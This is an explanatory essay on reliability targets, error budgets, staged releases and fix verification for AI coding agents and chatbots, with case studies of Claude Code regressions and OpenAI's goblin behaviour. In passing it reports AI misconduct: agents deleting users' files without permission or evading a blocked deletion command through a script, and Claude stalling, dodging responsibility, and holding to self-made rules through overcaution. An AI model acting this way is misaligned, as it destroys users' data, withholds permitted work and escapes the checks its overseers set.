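The easiest number to obtain is the tool's current success rate. If 94% of outputs are normally good, Pan suggests an objective of 92%. With only 200 graded sessions, an unchanged tool would score below 92% about 9% of the time, so the sample needs to be larger. An objective chosen this way helps the maker notice a regression, but it allows for every existing fault. If OpenAI had based its limit for language switching in Codex on the rate in October 2025, the bug would have been within the limit. Google's engineers also worry about the opposite mistake, in which a team whose service happens to perform very well commits to an unnecessarily strict objective.

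When a tool takes over work from people, their error rate can be too lenient a target, because an agent can make far more attempts than a person. If a developer introduces a bug in 5% of changes and an agent in 4%, but the agent makes three times as many changes, it introduces 12 bugs for every five of the developer's. One fault in an agent can also affect all its users on the same day, whereas people make different mistakes from one another. The human rate can also be hard to establish. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI often disagreed, so a clinician's own error rate would depend on which colleague did the grading.

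A maker can instead compare the cost of failures with the cost of preventing them. Suppose a tool has 12 million sessions a year, each failure costs the user a dollar, and each halving of the failure rate costs $50,000 (invented figures). Over a year, cutting the rate from 2.4% to 1.2% saves users $144,000. The next halving saves $72,000, and the one after that saves only $36,000, which is less than it costs. The maker should therefore stop at 0.6%, which gives an objective of 99.4%.

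This is the only one of the four methods that considers the cost of improvement, but the maker pays for prevention while users bear most of the losses. If a failure costs the maker only ten cents in refunds and support, the first halving saves it $14,400, and it has no financial reason to start. The maker also has to guess the cost of prevention before it knows the cause. Some losses, such as family photographs, have no agreed price.

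Google defines a good objective as the level of reliability that should keep almost all users happy, and below which they are likely to complain or leave. A maker can look for this level by comparing failure rates with support tickets, or by making the service slightly worse on purpose and watching what users do. Google's engineers urge great caution with such experiments. If an online shop slows its pages by 50 milliseconds and loses no sales, its customers may be content, or they may be staying only because it has no competitor yet.

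Users of AI tools also tolerate failures they haven't noticed. A developer who has just accepted a subtle bug may be satisfied with the agent. Others stop relying on the tool long before they stop using it, and check every line it writes. Their sessions still appear in the usage figures, although the tool may no longer save them any time.

The four methods can give very different numbers for the same tool, but they can serve different purposes. The baseline is best for detecting changes, and the cost comparison is best for deciding whether to pay for an improvement. If users want 95% and the tool achieves only 85%, the maker can set 95% as what Google calls an aspirational objective. The maker then tracks progress toward 95% but does not have to stop releases when the tool falls short.

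### What AI companies promise

AI companies publish reliability targets mainly for business customers, and these cover whether the service responds and how fast. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers 99.9% uptime and, for GPT-5.5, a speed of more than 50 tokens per second 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Service tiers* lists a 99.5% uptime target for its Priority Tier and only "best-effort availability" for its standard tier. Anthropic previously advertised 99.9% for the Priority Tier, which it no longer sells to new customers.

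Actual availability can be lower. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability for its API over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. A 99.5% target would have allowed about 11 hours.

The definition of a failure matters as much as the target percentage. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified in June 2026, sets a 99.5% uptime target for most models. Only server errors count, and they count as downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests fail for at least five minutes in a row. A service that failed on a steady 4% of requests all month would therefore have 100% uptime.

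Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers customers credits when uptime falls below 99.9%, but its *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) excludes problems caused by underlying software that makes a model crash repeatedly. The consultancy Redress Compliance reads Microsoft's agreement for its Azure OpenAI service as not protecting customers if model quality declines.

Companies that deploy AI tools have published similar targets. *Dashboards & Dragons*, by two Bloomberg engineers (Griffith and Furino, 2025), presents a demonstration objective that more than 99.9% of calls to a language model return no server error. It lists the correctness of the output as a separate problem. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets for Stage Groups* describes a 99.95% objective over 28 days for each of the company's product teams. This objective applies to GitLab's software in general and counts errors and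 slow responses.

None of these commitments covers correctness. The closest is Fin's offer to pay $1 million to customers in a programme for high-volume users if the agent resolves less than 65% of their conversations. But a conversation may still look resolved if a person accepts a wrong answer and leaves. Intercom's *Meet Fin 2* advertises a "99.9% accuracy rate", but this is a marketing claim, not a commitment.

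This is difficult partly because companies would first have to agree on what counts as a correct answer. *AgentSLA* (2025) noted that the field had no agreed model of quality for AI agents, and proposed one along with a language for writing agreements. A year later, *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) said researchers still had to work out how a contract should specify the uncertainty a customer will tolerate and how to measure the share of work that has been validated. A provider can count server errors from its own logs, but it could end up arguing with a customer over each disputed answer.

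### Failures that should have no budget

An error budget allows a certain number of failures. One of the separate budgets in the tianpan.co article allows 0.1% of responses to violate safety rules. At a million responses a day, 1,000 violations could occur every day without anyone having to act.

Combining grave failures with milder ones makes this worse. In *The CASE Framework*, actions beyond an agent's permitted scope count against the same budget as ordinary errors. A month with few ordinary errors therefore leaves room for more unauthorised actions, and the agent may even gain independence. Google's teams can use a healthy budget to release features faster, which is reasonable when the budget measures slow pages. It would be absurd for a maker to release features faster because its tool had deleted fewer users' files than the budget allowed.

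An average can also hide a group of users for whom the tool often fails. Suppose 0.1% of the million daily sessions run on an old operating system, and half of those fail. These 500 failures are only half of the 1,000 that a 99.9% target allows, so the maker can meet its objective even though the tool is unreliable for that group. OpenAI similarly cautions in *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT Conversations for Business and Enterprise Customers* (2026) that its availability figures are aggregates and that individual customers' availability may vary.

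Google's engineers suggest setting separate objectives for different groups and tracking how many customers have their objective met. This works for large groups but is unreliable for small ones. For example, a customer with ten sessions will have either a perfect record or a success rate of 90% or less.

For grave failures, the maker could instead set a target of zero. This could mean promising, for example, that its agent will never delete files it was not asked to delete. The maker cannot prove this by testing, and once the first such deletion breaks the promise, it doesn't help the maker decide what to do next.

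Alternatively, the maker could promise to investigate every confirmed deletion, following the severity scale's rule for permanent losses. It can keep this promise even after a deletion occurs. Google's engineers accept a similar rule for valuable requests that nobody retries, where investigating every failure may make business sense.

The second promise still implies a limit on the rate, because investigations take time. If a team can handle five a week and the agent has 7 million sessions a week, deletions can't exceed one in 1.4 million sessions, or cases will pile up and the team will be unable to keep the promise. The rule takes effect only after someone has lost files, so the maker also needs a limit to test against before release, like the ones aviation regulators set.

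As far as the rate is concerned, that limit is an error budget, since the maker releases the agent knowing that some users will probably lose files. But the maker has to investigate the first failure, whereas nobody has to do anything about failures that fall within an ordinary error budget.

### An example with three budgets

Suppose the maker of the agent with a million sessions a day has measured live traffic for 30 days. The table shows the rules it might adopt for three types of failure. All the figures in this example are invented.

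| | Wrong answers | Stalled sessions | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | The work does not do what the developer asked | Nothing happens for ten minutes, unless the agent is waiting for the developer | The agent deletes or overwrites data without permission |
| Measurement | A model grades 2,000 random sessions a day, and people check some of the grades | A program checks every session | A program logs every deletion and overwrite, and people check suspicious ones and user reports |
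| Baseline | 12% | 0.3% | No confirmed cases |
| Objective | No more than 14% | No more than 0.5% | Investigate every confirmed case |
| Budget for 30 days | 4.2 million sessions | 150,000 sessions | None |
| Alert | More than 14% over three days | More than 7.2% over one hour or 3% over six hours | One credible report |
| Agreed response | If the budget runs out, release only fixes | If the budget runs out, release only fixes | Require approval for that kind of command until engineers find the cause |

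The maker set the first objective slightly looser than the baseline and also tracks an aspirational objective of 10%. Support tickets had risen sharply in weeks when more than 0.5% of sessions stalled, so it based the second objective on what users would tolerate. Its alerts for stalled sessions use Google's burn rates of 14.4 and 6.

On the fifth day of the next month, a server update makes 9% of sessions stall. The average stall rate over the previous hour passes 7.2% after about 48 minutes, and the maker calls an engineer, who undoes the update two hours after it began. By then about 7,500 sessions have stalled, which is 5% of the budget and would be too few to require a review under Thurgood's policy. Ordinary stalls use another 60% of the budget over the month, so releases can continue.

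A week later, wrong answers rise from 12% to 18% after a new release. The burn rate is only about 1.3, but after two days the three-day average has reached 16%, and the maker investigates. By then, there have been about 120,000 more wrong answers than usual. If the maker had waited for the budget to run out, it would have investigated only after ten days and 600,000 extra wrong answers.

On the twentieth day, one developer reports that the agent deleted a folder outside the project. The deletion appears in the session's log. That afternoon, the maker starts requiring approval for all deletions outside the project folder, and two engineers begin looking for the cause.

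## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

After the agent deleted a developer's folder, the maker in this example required approval for such deletions while its engineers looked for the cause. It could also have rolled back its latest release or warned its users. The table lists a maker's possible responses to a failure, from strongest to weakest.

| Response | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
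| Remove the cause | The failure stops, and users don't have to do anything | Engineers must find the cause first, and the repair can contain a new bug |
| Roll back the change | It can work within hours, without a full diagnosis | Users lose whatever the change was for |
| Add a guard in the harness | It can prevent the harm whatever the cause | It misses some cases and blocks some harmless actions |
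| Narrow permissions | It limits the damage from failures that nobody has foreseen | It interrupts careful users and may push some into an unrestricted mode |
| Warn users | It is cheap, and users keep their choices | Many people ignore warnings |
| Record and accept | Engineers can work on worse problems | The failure continues and may become more common |

A maker doesn't have to try these in order. It often rolls back a change or adds a guard first, then removes the cause once engineers have found it.

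Rolling back a change works well for a fault in the serving infrastructure, because the maker controls the servers and can repair the service for everyone. Anthropic rolled back a change on Sonnet 4 although it hadn't reproduced the bug there. A guard that checks outputs helps only if it can recognise the bad ones. It can catch a Thai word in an English answer, but not an answer that is slightly worse than it should have been. Warning users does little good, because they can't choose which server answers them.

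A harness fault usually comes from a piece of code or an instruction, which engineers can remove completely once they find it. But if the tool runs on users' own machines, people who don't update it will keep the fault. For a severe failure, the maker may have to stop old versions from connecting.

Learned behaviour is harder to remove. The maker has to change the model's training, which takes time and may only make the behaviour less common. OpenAI's update for sensitive conversations, for example, reduced inadequate responses by an estimated 65% to 80%. The maker therefore often needs a guard or narrower permissions as well. In the goblin case, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples containing creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 still needed the stopgap instruction in Codex. The instruction told the model to avoid creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously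 relevant", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. An instruction is enough for goblins because ignoring it does little harm, but for file deletions OpenAI also added automatic checks.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic traced about six weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes it had made.

The first was a remedy for an occasional failure. When Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in February, Claude Code defaulted to high reasoning effort, which lets the model think for longer. Sometimes it thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and it used a lot of tokens. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort avoided the very long waits and was much faster on most tasks, but slightly less intelligent. On 4 March, Anthropic made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product.

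Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup and made the effort setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. Some may have been content with it, but others probably never thought about the setting. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff". Its tests had detected a small loss of quality, but Anthropic had underestimated how much it would matter to users.

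Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of more than 6,800 Claude sessions. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, she found that Claude was giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission about ten times a day, compared with never in early March. She connected the decline to a February change that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that this change affected only the display, and told users who wanted more thinking to raise the effort setting. Laurenzo's logs could show that Claude's behaviour had changed, but not which of Anthropic's changes was responsible.

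The second change was meant to make it faster and cheaper to resume an idle session. Anthropic caches a processed copy of each conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess it for every request, and deletes the copy after a period of inactivity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Cherny, in which a user who returned after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens would use up a significant part of their usage limit with the next message.

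On 26 March, Anthropic therefore began clearing the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to do this once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. As a result, Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. The repeated clearing also prevented the cache from working properly. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits unusually fast, so the change probably increased usage instead of reducing it as intended.

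The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the tool. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic released a fix on 10 April.

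Anthropic described idle sessions as a "corner case", but they were normal for Willison. He had 11 sessions open that he had left for an hour or more, and he estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

Anthropic was already using an automated reviewer when it released the bug. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (9 March 2026) describes a team of agents that checked nearly every change at the company. Engineers later gave this tool the faulty changes again. With access to all the relevant code, it found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This is only one bug, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the newer reviewer raises on correct changes.

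More review doesn't necessarily solve the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October, Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code, and one change had gone through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Even with that much review, a reviewer may not learn from the code that many people leave their sessions open until the next day.

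The third change was an instruction to write less. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, the company told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the instruction on 20 April.

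Anthropic did not say how many evaluations it ran. If it ran enough, the score on one would probably drop by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation when scores on the same evaluation drop for two models. InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic removed the limit. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", which differ from that limit, so both accounts could be true.

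Anthropic then announced new release rules:

- More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt must go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- Changes intended for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that could make the model less intelligent will get a longer trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

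The evaluations might well have caught the length limit. Using the public version would have helped less with the caching bug, because the display change hid the bug there too. More evaluations alone would not have prevented the reasoning-effort mistake, because Anthropic already knew that medium effort reduced quality. A gradual release could have shown how users felt about medium effort before it became everyone's default.

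### What a remedy costs everyone else

The change in reasoning effort made the long waits less common, but it also made Claude slightly worse in sessions that had never frozen. To decide whether such a remedy is worthwhile, a maker can calculate its average effect on a session:

net benefit per session = failures prevented per session × loss per failure − loss added to an average session

Suppose 1% of sessions freeze for ten minutes at high effort, and medium effort prevents four in five of these freezes (all figures here are invented). Switching to medium effort then saves an average of 4.8 seconds per session by preventing freezes. It also makes every session ten seconds faster, for a total average saving of 14.8 seconds per session.

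But the share of sessions in which the developer has to redo the agent's work rises from 10% to 12%, and redoing it takes 15 minutes each time. This adds an average of 18 seconds per session. Over a million sessions, users save about 4,100 hours but lose 5,000.

If the remedy raised repeated work by about 1.6 percentage points, the harm would cancel the benefit, and an ordinary benchmark could easily miss a rise that small. Even to have an 80% chance of detecting the full rise from 10% to 12%, the maker would need about 3,800 sessions at each setting. Freezes are much easier to notice, so a maker can see that its remedy reduces them but miss the increase in repeated work.

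Some of the savings may also go to the maker. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic cleared the old reasoning to cut its own costs, and The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links changes of this kind to a shortage of computing power. Outsiders can't determine the motive, but a maker that counts its own savings in the calculation should list them separately from its users' gains. Otherwise, it may approve a change that leaves every user worse off.

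A remedy does much less harm if it affects only the sessions at risk. Anthropic could perhaps have kept high effort and made it clearer that the model was still thinking. This would not have saved any tokens, but it would have addressed the problem of sessions looking frozen without making other sessions worse.

The same calculation applies to requests for approval. If one session in a million ends in a deletion that wastes 40 hours of the user's time, the average loss is 0.14 seconds per session. A five-second approval request that appears in one session in 50 takes an average of 0.1 seconds per session, so it is worthwhile if it prevents at least 70% of the deletions. If the request appeared in every session, it would take up about 35 times as much time as the deletions. A maker that gives extra weight to large losses can justify more interruptions, but people who have to approve everything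 may stop reading the requests.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to prevent harm in mental health conversations, and that this made it less useful to many people without mental health problems, as Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports. He said new tools would allow OpenAI to relax most of the restrictions safely. A broad restriction is easier to justify as a stopgap for a severe failure than as a permanent remedy, because the maker can replace it once a more precise remedy is available.

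Too much caution can also be a failure. In November 2026, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Anthropic denied this and said Claude had been too cautious, holding too firmly to rules it had set for itself during long tasks, according to La Nación's *Programadores acusan a la IA Claude de “sabotear” su trabajo*. The company did admit to degrading answers about AI research during the first two days after it launched its Fable 5 model, but said this was a mistake it had quickly corrected.

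### Releasing a change in stages

In a **staged release**, the maker gives a change to a small share of users first and checks the results before extending it to more. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the first group the canary and everyone else the control. If a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, it adds one percentage point to the overall failure rate. Engineers have to look at the two groups separately because such a small rise could go unnoticed among other errors.

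Google warns against replacing the old version everywhere and comparing results before and after, because engineers might, for example, compare a weekend with a working day after a Monday release. If both versions run at the same time, changes in how people use the service affect both groups. Google also strongly advises testing only one change at a time. Anthropic released the caching bug while medium effort was still the default, so complaints from late March and early April could have come from either change.

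For a coding agent, the maker should keep each session on one version. Otherwise a bad answer from the new version stays in the conversation and can cause a failure that engineers attribute to the old one. The trial also has to be long enough, and Google recommends at least the length of one unit of work. In a 30-minute trial of the caching change, no session could have gone idle for an hour under the new version.

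The choice of measures limits what a trial can find. Google suggests starting with the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, and adding less clear measures when the trial group is larger. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a first system that mostly found crashes, memory problems, and slow or unavailable services, and prevented several dozen bugs a month. After later improvements, the system caught 82% more bad releases than in the previous quarter, while staged releases rose 28%. That is about 42% more catches per staged release, though some of the increase could have come from a higher share of releases being bad. A system that looks only for crashes and delays would have missed Claude's lost reasoning, because the model continued to answer.

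Even with a perfect measure, a small group will not reveal very rare failures. The table shows the stages of a change to the coding agent with a million sessions a day, assuming each stage lasts ten days.

| Share of sessions with the change | Sessions in ten days | Expected cases of a 0.25% failure | Chance of at least one case of a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 250 | about 10% |
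| 10% | 1 million | 2,500 | about 63% |
| 100% | 10 million | 25,000 | over 99.99% |

If the old version also had about 250 cases per 100,000 sessions, a rise to 300 would stand out in the first stage, because such a count varies by chance by only about 16 on average. But a failure that happens once in a million sessions will probably not appear until the second stage. The rule of three implies that the maker would have to keep 1% of sessions on the new version for 300 days without a failure to rule out that rate.

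For a severe failure, the maker therefore needs a safeguard before the first stage. It can also test the riskiest conditions separately. In the earlier invented example, one in 50,000 sessions with full access and no protection had a deletion, so about two would be expected in 100,000 such sessions. The maker should run these sessions on disposable machines so that nobody loses files.

### Confirming a fix

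To find out whether a remedy worked, the maker has to measure the failure the same way before and after. If engineers replace the automatic grader when they release the fix, the measured failure rate may fall because the new grader misses more cases. They can avoid this by grading the old sessions again with the new grader. The mix of sessions also has to stay similar. A fix for failures in long conversations will seem to work if people start keeping their conversations short because of a new warning.

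A failure rate can fall by chance after a fix that did nothing. Suppose a maker checks 10,000 sessions a week and the true failure rate stays at 0.25%. There will be an average of 25 failures a week, and most weeks will have between 15 and 35. If engineers act after a week with 35, the next week will probably be better whatever they did. They should compare the new rate with a long baseline or with a group that didn't get the fix.

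The number of sessions needed depends on what the maker wants to show. If a failure occurred in 0.25% of sessions, 1,200 clean sessions are enough to say that the rate has fallen. But a test of that size would still have a 22% chance of finding no failures if the fix had only halved the rate. To show that the rate is below a tenth of its old value, the maker needs about 12,000 clean sessions. Training often reduces a learned behaviour without removing it, so the maker may need to detect a partial fall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.25% to 0.125%, the maker needs about 19,000 sessions from each version.

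When engineers know the trigger, they need far fewer tests. For the caching bug, a tester could leave a session idle for an hour, send several messages and check whether the model still had its recent reasoning. The old version should fail this test and the new one should pass. If the old version also passes, the test is not recreating the fault, so the new version's pass does not show that the fix worked.

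The maker also has to keep monitoring the tool after the repair. In September 2025, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by its infrastructure bugs. Ten minutes later, it announced on its status page that it had deployed remedies for each bug, but it kept the incident open for another five days. If it had checked only the models on the original list, it could have closed the incident while Opus 3 was still degraded.

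A failure can return in another form. When Anthropic removed its workaround for a missing token, it exposed a compiler bug that the workaround had been hiding. A model trained to avoid goblins may mention raccoons more often, and an agent that can't run one deletion command may write a short program that deletes the same files. The maker should therefore measure how often the harm occurs by any mechanism, as well as how often the original mechanism recurs. For deletions, it would count every session in which the agent deleted users' files without their permission, whatever method it used.

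Finally, engineers should keep a test for the failure and run it on later versions, because someone may remove an odd-looking line of code years later without knowing why it was there. After the 2025 faults, Anthropic planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, because a routine change, such as one to load balancing, can bring back a problem without a new version of the model. The maker also has to check from time to time that its oldest tests still detect the fault, since a test that looks for the word "goblin", for example, will always pass if someone has blocked that word.

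### When to reopen an accepted failure

If a maker decides to leave a failure alone, it should record the failure's rate and severity, the expected cost of a repair, and the reasons for the decision. Anyone reviewing the decision later can then check whether those reasons still hold.

- **More people use the tool.** Suppose a maker accepts a failure that costs users 20 hours a month because a repair would take 400 hours of engineering. If use grows tenfold, the repair pays for itself in two months instead of 20.
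- **The tool gets new permissions.** A wrong folder name in a chat answer does little harm, but an agent that can run commands may destroy the folder, even if the model makes the mistake no more often than before.
- **A new group starts using the tool.** A developer may recognise a made-up function name at once, while someone with no programming experience may spend an evening on it. The new group may also meet the trigger more often, as people who leave their sessions idle did with the caching bug.
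- **The rate rises.** OpenAI investigated the goblins a second time for this reason. The maker can decide in advance how large an increase will reopen the case, and choose a threshold that it has enough sessions to detect.

The slowdown from a repair can also shrink over time. Anthropic, for example, found that an exact search for the most likely tokens was no longer much slower than an approximate one.

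A maker should attach conditions for reconsidering the decision to each record of an accepted failure, because it can't rely on engineers to remember them all. For language switching in Codex at 0.25% of sessions, the record might require a new decision if the rate passes 0.35%, if monthly sessions double or if the tool gains access to customer messages (these conditions are invented). A program can check the first two automatically. Reviewers have to check the third whenever they consider a new permission for the tool, because the added access may not change the failure rate.
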